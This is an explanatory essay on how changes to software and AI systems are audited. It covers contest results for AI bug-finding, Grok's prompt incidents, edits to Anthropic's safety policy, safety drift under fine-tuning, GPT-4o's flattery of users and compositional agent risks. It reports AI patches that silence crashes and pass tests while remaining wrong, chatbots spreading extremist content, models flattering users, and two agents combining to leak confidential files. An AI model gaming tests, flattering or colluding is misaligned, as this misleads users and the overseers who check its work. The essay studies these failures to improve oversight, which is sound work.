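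Zhang and colleagues compared the AI systems with plain fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The AI systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing could not, 15 of them in diff tasks.

| | Diff tasks | Full scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scored tasks | 32 | 16 |
| Planted flaws | 30 | 33 |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 12 hours |
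| Flaws found by AI systems but not by plain fuzzing | 15 (50%) | 7 (21%) |

The AI systems could read the changed lines, work out what kind of input would reach them, and write that input. This worked even for some flaws in curl where the next piece of code to call is determined only while the program runs, so the route can't be traced from the text alone. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code, but they found no diff flaws that teams without it had missed. Knowing the location therefore seems to have helped mainly because a language model could reason about it.

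The 15 and the seven leave out every flaw that plain fuzzing could also find, so they are not detection rates. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. At least two of the nine missed flaws were in diff tasks, both in curl. Triggering them required encryption or similar calculations in which the models' errors accumulated. The systems together therefore found at most 28 of the 30 flaws in diff tasks (93%) and at least 26 of the 33 in full scans (79%). The gap between the two detection rates may be much smaller than the table suggests.

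The two sets of flaws also differed in difficulty. Curl appeared only in diff tasks, while systemd (a core part of many Linux systems) and shadowsocks (a tool for getting around internet censorship) appeared only in full scans. The organisers gave systemd and shadowsocks mostly flaws that fuzzing could find, to test how well the AI systems wrote patches and recognised duplicates. Those two programs had nine of the 33 full-scan flaws, and few of the nine could have shown an advantage for AI over fuzzing.

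Other full-scan flaws were unusually hard to test for. Six were hangs or out-of-memory errors in one part of PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, and one easily triggered hang kept stopping the tests before they reached the deeper flaws. Meanwhile, at least two of the diff flaws were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests that a language model would probably recognise. A fairer test would hide the same flaw in the same program and give one system the diff and another only the finished code.

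### A change in one place, a flaw in another

A diff shows where the code changed, but the flaw may be somewhere else. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of an old bug in code that the program's settings disable. If a diff changes the settings, an attacker can reach the bug even though the faulty code itself hasn't changed. Kim, Min and colleagues, who built the winning team's patching system, likewise warn in *PATCHISLAND* (2026) that the flaw in a diff task need not be in the modified code.

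This also happens outside contests. In April 2026, Anthropic described a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The mistake dated from 2003 but became a security problem only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. To catch the flaw, a reviewer in 2010 would have needed to understand an assumption in the 2003 code as well as the new lines.

In diff tasks, the winning team's system dealt with this by running each suspicious input on both versions and reporting a flaw only if the input crashed the new version but not the old one. This test works wherever the faulty line is, because it compares the programs' behavior, not their code. The diff is still useful for choosing inputs, much as the training data helped the auditing agents decide how to question a fine-tuned model.

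The same test excludes every crash that occurs in both versions, and the contest awarded no points for those crashes in diff tasks. That is reasonable if the only question is whether to accept the change, but any flaw already in the baseline remains unfixed.

### How many bugs come from changes?

How much this matters depends on how many flaws are old. The best-known figure comes from *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), in which Xiaogang Zhu and Marcel Böhme studied about 23,000 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. They classified 77% of the bugs as regressions, meaning that they could identify a change that had introduced the bug. They could not identify such a change for the other 23%, or about 5,300 bugs.

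The share of regressions depends heavily on how long a project has been under test. The first bug that the service reports in a project has only a 20% chance of being a regression. After a few hundred reports, the chance is 92%. This would make sense if the first months of testing clear out the old bugs that fuzzing can find, so that most later discoveries come from new code. So a project that has never had a full scan should probably start with one, but after years of testing, most newly found bugs are likely to come from the latest changes.

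The study counts only bugs that a fuzzer found, so I would not read the 77% as the share of all flaws that change audits could catch. Years of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw, and old flaws like it stay out of the statistics until somebody finds them another way. A regression also may not be visible in the diff, because the change may have made an old mistake reachable, and even a new mistake can look sensible.

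### What human reviewers miss

For most of the history of software, colleagues have audited each other's changes. *Modern Code Review* (2018), a study of Google by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, shows that this work can be light. The median change had 24 modified lines, most changes had a single reviewer, and developers spent about three hours a week on reviews. These figures predate AI agents that can produce code faster than anyone can read it.

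Larger changes are harder to review well. SmartBear, which sells review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because reviewers reported fewer defects per line in longer changes. The longest flawed diff in DARPA's contest was more than three times the 400-line limit. SmartBear's evidence is weaker than its advice suggests, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and longer changes may simply have had fewer per line.

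In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better reviewers. The developers had the complete application, so this result counts against reading whole programs as much as against reading diffs.

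Reviewers miss vulnerabilities partly because they are usually thinking about something else. Larissa Braz and colleagues tested 150 developers in *Less is More* (2022) and found that asking them to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve detection further. These experiments also didn't test flaws planted by a determined attacker, such as the backdoor that a trusted contributor slipped into XZ Utils, a compression tool.

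### Changes written by AI

AI agents and humans make risky code changes at different rates. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for potential breaking changes in open-source Python projects. A breaking change can stop other code from working, such as renaming a function that other programs call. Their tool found at least one potential breaking change in 3.45% of the file edits by AI agents and 7.40% of those by humans.

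For some kinds of maintenance, however, agents' file edits were more likely than humans' to contain a potential breaking change. The rates were 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for humans when restructuring existing code, and 9.35% and 4.95% for routine chores. A plausible reason is that reorganising a program requires knowing which parts depend on which, whereas a feature can often be added without touching old code. The human contributions were much larger, at about 36 files each compared with five for the agents, so the two groups were probably doing different work.

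The tool reads only the diff, so it can detect that a function has a new name but not whether any other program uses that function. Some of the changes it flags will therefore harm nobody.

DARPA's contest provides a harsher test of AI-written changes, because each patch had a clear purpose that reviewers could check it against. Zhang and colleagues examined patches that had passed every automatic check. On manual review, 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 by one of the winning team's own agents (46%) were wrong.

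Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. A patch for an image library removed the crash but made it produce wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for shadowsocks, added a stray instruction that made part of the encoding code unreachable. The two highest-scoring systems in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a language model criticise the patch.

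These changes were small and had a known goal and tests to run, which are about the best conditions for auditing a change. Even so, passing the tests was poor evidence that a patch was correct.

AI reviewers can help with this if they see more than the diff. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained to explore the whole repository and run code. OpenAI reports that this access let the reviewer catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's rerun of its own reviewer on the Claude Code bug also suggests that seeing more than the diff helps.

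OpenAI's engineers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments, so a good share of the comments were useful. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI chose to let it miss some, because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. This choice is sensible for a tool that assists people, but it means that a lack of comments shouldn't be treated as approval.

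### Scanning everything

Full scans have also found previously unknown flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 that the systems in DARPA's contest found besides the planted ones. (DARPA had announced 18 in August 2025.) The systems found at least 13 of the 25 in full scans and at least six in diff tasks.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came fourth in the contest, which found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown. The system had two AI strategies for finding flaws in diff tasks and six for full scans, some of them specific to one programming language. In a talk about the contest, o2lab, the group behind the system, listed the size of the search space in full scans as one of the difficulties.

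Preparing a large program for scanning can also be difficult. Preparing Wireshark, a network analysis tool with 4.9 million lines of code, used about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues think this probably caused the second- and third-placed systems to stall partway through the contest. They attribute most of the difference in the teams' scores to such breakdowns rather than to skill at finding flaws.

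DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but the winning team spent about $103,000 on 53 projects, or nearly $2,000 each. The figures presumably differ because DARPA's tasks were smaller than whole projects. Either amount is small for an occasional scan of important software, but it would add up quickly for a team that repeated the scan after every change.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million in total for using their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

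Newer general-purpose models have found flaws that survived decades of review. The oldest that Anthropic described in its April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what the search cost.

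Discoveries like this prove that earlier change audits missed something, sometimes for decades. They are weaker evidence of how much full scans have improved, because a list of successes leaves out the flaws the model missed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

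## How are edits to prompts, rules and safety policies checked?

AI companies also change their systems by editing ordinary sentences. Anyone can read such an edit, but its effect is harder to predict than that of most code changes. A function in a program runs only when called, but a model reads its whole system prompt before every answer, so one new sentence can alter conversations on any subject. It may also alter them in ways its author didn't intend. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, explaining that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word.

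### Three layers of written rules

The system prompt is the layer closest to the user. Edits to it take effect as soon as the developer deploys them, and the developer can undo them just as quickly.

Besides the prompt, developers usually have a longer document on how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. They use these documents in training, so an edit normally reaches users only in a later model, along with every other change to that model's training. To isolate the edit's effect, a developer would have to train two models identically except for the edited passage. Comparing the old and new wording in one model's prompt takes much less compute, but it only tests how the model follows text in its prompt. Training on the text could have wider effects, as training on insecure code did.

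Auditors can also check the training against the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data or processes that don't fit the constitution.

A safety framework contains rules for the company, not the model. It lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards each one requires. Editing the framework doesn't change the model, but may change whether the company can release the model.

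### Two edits to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim instead. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

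404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed Grok's behavior on an "unauthorized modification" to its prompt. The edit, made at about 3:15 a.m., directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, somebody had circumvented it. The reviewers therefore never had the chance to judge the edit. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Two such cases in about three months suggest that too many people could change the live prompt by themselves.

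xAI promised extra checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. As IT-Online reported, it also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the cause was an update that xAI had made to code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) reports that one of these instructions began "You tell it like it is". The update was live for 16 hours.

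According to the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the language model itself was not at fault. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. NPR reports that on 8 July xAI also removed a directive that had encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims, so the revived instructions may not have been the only cause.

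xAI's May measures were sensible but poorly matched to the July failure. If the old instructions arrived through separate code, as xAI says, a reviewer who compared only the old and new prompt files might have found no difference. It would be safer to compare everything the model receives just before it answers, because the revived instructions would have appeared there as added lines. The reviewer would still have had to guess that "You tell it like it is" could contribute to praise for Hitler, and few people would have guessed that from the sentence alone.

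### Comparing the answers before and after

Testers can avoid such guesses by running the same model on the same questions with the old prompt and the new one. The weights are identical, so if the other settings are too, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the edit. Almost any questions would probably have exposed the May edit. If Grok had mentioned genocide in only one answer in ten, a tester who asked 30 questions about baseball or cooking would have had a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

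The July edit would have been harder to catch. According to Storyboard18, xAI said the update made Grok refer directly to existing posts on X, even when they contained extremist views. A tester who asked polite questions outside any thread might have found nothing wrong, so the test set would have needed threads with extremist posts for Grok to reply to. Google DeepMind's diffing agent had similar trouble with planted instructions that applied only in certain situations.

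Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how to trace a known problem to a particular sentence. The two sentences that limited the length of Claude's messages were one of three changes that had hurt the product, along with the bug that discarded old reasoning and a lower default level of reasoning effort. Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic says the result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was at first hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback.

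To examine the system prompt, the engineers used *ablation*, which means removing a line and measuring what happens. If $S$ is the complete prompt, the effect of line $i$ is

$$\text{effect}_i = \text{score}(S) - \text{score}(S \text{ without } i),$$

and a negative number means that the line does harm in the company of all the others. That last part matters, since Anthropic found that the length limits had damaged coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the sentences in an otherwise empty prompt could have missed this. The 3% fall appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation.

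Ablation can miss two lines that do the same damage. If both ask for short answers, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both seem harmless. The engineer then has to remove lines in pairs or larger groups, and even a 20-line prompt has 190 pairs. With 40 harmless lines and a 5% false positive rate for each test, about two will also look harmful by chance, so the engineer should repeat any finding on fresh tasks.

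Running the original tests for more weeks would probably not have caught the damage. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every model affected by a change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

The lower effort setting was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests detected the loss in quality but the company misjudged how much it mattered. The tests had shown that the model would do slightly worse on most tasks and answer much faster, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

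InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the length limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced the fix. Other users complained that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs showed this. Comparing versions of a prompt does not show which model receives it.

### Nine versions of a safety policy

Reviewers can compare versions of a safety policy by imagining a situation and working out what each version would require. This is the nearest equivalent to running test questions, which can't be done with a policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suits this method because the company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,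 a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. For most recent updates it also provides a "redline", a copy with the edits marked.

Comparing versions of a policy clause by clause is a good way to find deleted promises. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, dated March 2025. On its website, Anthropic said the update added a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, but didn't mention the promise this replaced. It did mention that promise in the policy's changelog, where it explained the change by saying that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in neat levels.

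Few people noticed the change until May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) then accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic replied, correctly, that the policy did define the abilities that would call for level 4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was nearing those abilities, and the new policy did not include them. A redline would have quickly shown this change to anyone who had missed it by relying on the website's summary.

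Redlines are less useful for judging how much an edit matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 and changed little more than a footnote. Level 3 security had never covered theft of the model's weights by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new footnote also excluded "sophisticated insiders" in general. Anthropic called the change minor, arguing that few employees could steal the weights and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards. Critics answered that the term covered anyone with access to systems that process the weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. To judge the edit, a reader needs the definition of the term, the number of employees it covers and the date of the next release. Anthropic had not published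 the number of employees.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite, so readers learn little from comparing it with version 2.2 clause by clause. It is more useful to compare how the two versions apply to a model that could help cause a catastrophe and lacks adequate safeguards. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy such a model, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" for managing the risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic lists the safeguards the whole industry should have, but doesn't promise to adopt all of them alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In return, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months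 and a roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stopped while its competitors continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later worked on this one at Anthropic, gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One original aim had been to force companies to work on safeguards urgently. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the old rules had put "enormous" pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though not that it had actually made unreasonable decisions.

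Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that they might revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening the company that same week with penalties over limits on military use of its models. The timing is weak evidence that the threat caused a rewrite of this length. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) argued that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. I find GovAI's view the most persuasive, although it depends on whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise, and comparing the old and new texts can't settle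 that.

### A definition that changes other clauses

An edit to a policy can also change the effect of text that was not edited, much as a code change can expose an old bug. Version 3.4, of July 2026, revised the threshold at which Anthropic considers AI research to be automated. A doubling in the pace of AI progress counts if AI plausibly caused much of it, but AI merely keeping the pace from falling does not. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its former rate, but AI tools kept it at the former rate. AI would have tripled the pace, but the threshold would not be crossed unless the models could also replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

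Anthropic explains that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend could well continue without speeding up. That is a reasonable argument about the threshold, but the policy also uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model, and both promises to delay development apply only to such models. If the older wording is read as covering the case above, the edit postpones all of these duties without changing their text. The changelog explains the new threshold at length but doesn't mention this effect.

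The same version reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. But it also required Anthropic to tell the public when it redacts something. Version 3.2 had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. So the updates since February have not all weakened the policy, and counting the stricter and looser clauses would not show how much each one matters.

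### Who keeps track of the edits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies* that includes every version of Anthropic's policy. A redline normally compares a version only with the one before it, but readers can use the index to compare the first version directly with the latest and see what has changed since 2023.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In 2025, the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its website, including pledges to share information about AI risks and to research bias. Anthropic appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (2025). Anthropic has since created an archive for its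 newer safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company completes or substantially changes, so that readers can compare the result with the original goal.

A tracker that follows only one document can miss a second one. Just before a California AI safety law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. A redline of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not show that this framework exists, even though the framework is the document that the law makes binding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

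A company can also change what a rule means in practice without editing it. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model whose rate was 71.9% a week later, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI likewise defended a release in February 2026 by calling the wording of its framework ambiguous. Watchtower caught these cases because it also compares the rules with what the companies do. Anthropic has promised an outside review roughly once a year, but to check only whether it followed its main procedures.

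Tracking edits also doesn't show whether a policy was weak from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead scored the complete frameworks of twelve companies against a common standard. The median score was about 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score only 54%. Many commitments were so vague that the researchers had difficulty telling whether a company had kept them.

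## Can changes that each look harmless add up to harm?

Reviewers can judge every change correctly by itself and still end up with a harmful system. Small losses can add up over many updates, a problem called drift. Changes that are harmless alone can interact to cause harm. An attacker can also split a harmful change into innocent-looking parts and keep one of them out of the record. These problems need different checks because reviewers can detect drift only in the total effect of the updates, interactions only in the combined system, and an unrecorded part only in the product that people install.

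### Small losses that add up

A new drug often has to be shown only to be no more than an agreed amount worse than an existing one. This amount is called the *non-inferiority margin*. If each trial compares the new drug with the last successful one, a series of successes can end with a drug much worse than the first, a problem statisticians call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen to medical software that learns from data, such as a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries.

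They judge the software by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). If $m_k(f)$ is the score of version $f$ on measure $k$, and $\epsilon$ is the margin, then a new version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ when

$$m_k(f') \geq m_k(f) - \epsilon \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

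In other words, the new version may be slightly worse on one measure as long as it is better on the other.

In one simulation, the margin is 5 percentage points, and each update lowers one of two measures by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, with the measures switching roles each time. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 updates, both are 12.5 points lower, which is two and a half times the margin. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a manufacturer keeps making its software simpler or cheaper by using fewer measurements from each patient.

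Requiring each update to improve something doesn't prevent the decline, because the developer can keep trading one measure for the other. With only one measure, every acceptable update would be a real improvement. But if a looser check rejects an update only when a score falls by more than some tolerance, even a single measure can drift.

The figure of 12.5 points applies if the policy approves every update. In the simulation, approval depended on patient data, and the policy approved only about nine of some 200 proposals. Both measures still fell by about seven points. Feng and colleagues compared this policy with two others, both in this simulation and in one where the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity.

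| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline (first version: 78.8%) | Rise, then ups and downs (first version: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the first version stopped the steady decline almost at once, because the second update already left both measures below where they started. This policy worked badly when the software had improved a lot. Almost any later version was still better than the first, so the policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the improvement. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

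### The price of preventing drift

Even with the right baseline, a bad update will sometimes pass because each test relies on limited data. The chance of such a mistake grows with every new proposal.

Feng and colleagues therefore give the policy an error budget. Each proposal $t$ uses up an amount $\alpha_t$, the chance of wrongly approving it that the test allows, and the total for the tests in any recent window of time may not exceed $\alpha$:

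$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_t \leq \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.2 and a window of 15 steps, the policy allows about one bad approval every 75 steps on average. If it spreads this error budget evenly, each proposal gets about 0.013, much less than the 0.05 that the simpler policies allow. Testing a proposal against many old versions uses no more of the budget than testing it against one, because the policy starts with the oldest and stops at the first failure. The budget becomes available again as old tests leave the window. If the window were infinite, the budget would never be replenished, and the policy would eventually be able to approve almost nothing.

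A stricter test needs more data, so it also delays good updates. In another simulation, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. All the updating policies ended with a specificity of about 95% or 96%. Averaged over the whole run, however, specificity was 92.8% when the policy approved everything, 87.9% when it compared each proposal with the last approved version, and 85.8% with the error budget. The stricter policies would therefore have produced more false positives among the early patients.

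The error guarantee also assumes that future data will resemble past data. Feng and colleagues tested a case where patient data kept shifting, so updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. The policy with the error budget approved some of these updates at the wrong time. Average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the developer had never updated the software. A bad approval is hard to define when data shift this way, because an update that looks bad this month may look good next month.

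*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces this guarantee with a weaker one that allows for shifting data. The software may abstain from a prediction, for instance by leaving the case to a doctor, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss $\delta$. If the data shift only gradually, the average loss stays below $\delta + \epsilon$. This limits the average harm but does not ensure that any particular update is good, and it is useful only where somebody else can take over the difficult cases.

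### Drift in language models

Medical classifiers have a few agreed measures, but fine-tuning a language model can damage abilities that the developer isn't measuring. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on one subject after another, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each. After each step, they scored the model's safety out of 100 based on its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its lack of bias. They repeated the series with a defence that keeps training away from directions in the weights that matter for safety.

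| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

The order of the subjects hardly mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning left a score between 40.5 and 44.9 whatever order the first three came in. These are small models from 2023, and newer ones may hold up better.

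The series with the defence is a better example of drift than the ordinary fine-tunes, which lose 13 points in the first step. A loss that large should alarm any auditor who measures safety at all. With the defence, no step loses more than three points, so a rule that allowed a loss of three points per update would accept all five updates, even though the total loss is almost ten.

The first few steps may also be a poor guide to the later ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) measured safety during individual fine-tuning runs and found that it fell slowly at first and then collapsed in Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B declined more evenly on one of the two datasets. Useful abilities can even rise before they fall. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trained a Llama model on a growing collection of documents, and its answers improved at first, which would have given an auditor good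 reason to approve the early updates, but got worse as the updates accumulated.

### Changes that are harmful together

The best-known case of changes that may have interacted is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. The update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used user feedback, to its memory and to the freshness of its data. OpenAI suspects that each of these contributed to the flattery, and it has found that memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

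OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight, so the effects of small changes could add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 1.2 points. With any one change, the honest answer still wins by 1.8 points, so the model would look honest in separate tests of each change. With two changes, the honest answer wins by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.6, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

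The combined model also passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, safety tests and small user trial. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but a flattering model can do harm without one. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked. OpenAI has since said that overruling the uneasy expert testers was the wrong decision, and that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the trial results look good.

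This example is still weaker evidence of an interaction than its fame suggests, because OpenAI describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. The signal based on users' clicks may have caused most of the harm by itself. If so, the main problem was a single bad change that its own test failed to detect.

### Why safety may not survive combination

With adapters, the source of the problem is easier to see. Take two successive tables of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and ignore everything else in the model. One adapter changes the first table by $\Delta_1$, and another changes the second by $\Delta_2$. For an input $a$, the model with both adapters computes

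$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1)\,a = W_2 W_1 a + W_2 \Delta_1 a + \Delta_2 W_1 a + \Delta_2 \Delta_1 a.$$

A test of the first adapter alone covers the term $W_2 \Delta_1 a$, and a test of the second alone covers $\Delta_2 W_1 a$. Neither test can detect the last term, $\Delta_2 \Delta_1 a$, because it exists only when both adapters are present. Real adapters usually change many layers, which creates many such terms. Most are probably small, because otherwise combining adapters would rarely work, but only a test of the combined model can confirm that.

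*Palette* (2026) describes a condition under which adapters can be safely added together. Each of its adapters makes a model refuse less in one subject, for users with permission. During training, each adapter also learns to reproduce the original model's activations on all other subjects, so that it changes almost nothing there. If this works, a question about one subject activates only one adapter, and the extra term nearly disappears. A question that falls under two of the subjects may not be protected this way, so an auditor should test such questions on the combined model.

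The same difficulty affects AI agents that share tools. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, an agent that can read confidential files but can't send anything could leak the files by working with an agent that can send messages but can't read the files. The proof relies only on a dangerous ability requiring two others at once. If every dangerous ability followed from a single other ability, one of the agents would be dangerous alone, and testing them separately would be enough.

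*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that testing agents one at a time, however strictly, cannot always prevent dangerous combinations without also forbidding safe ones. If agent A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, a test must approve all four agents to allow both pairs. It then also allows A1 with B1, which may be dangerous. Rejecting A1 or B1 would prevent that danger but also forbid a safe pair. The theorem shows only that such combinations can exist, not that they are common. A developer who knows which abilities are dangerous together can still check for them whenever an agent gets a new tool.

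The problem can also lie in the starting model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can pass every test of its answers and still become misaligned after a single harmless update, so passing such tests before an update doesn't guarantee that the model will be aligned after it.

### A backdoor that was not in the repository

Drift and interaction can happen when everyone is honest, but the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems depend on, was deliberate. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Jia Tan then did mostly useful work for more than two years. Lasse Collin, the unpaid maintainer, had little time for the project and gradually let Jia Tan accept changes and publish releases.

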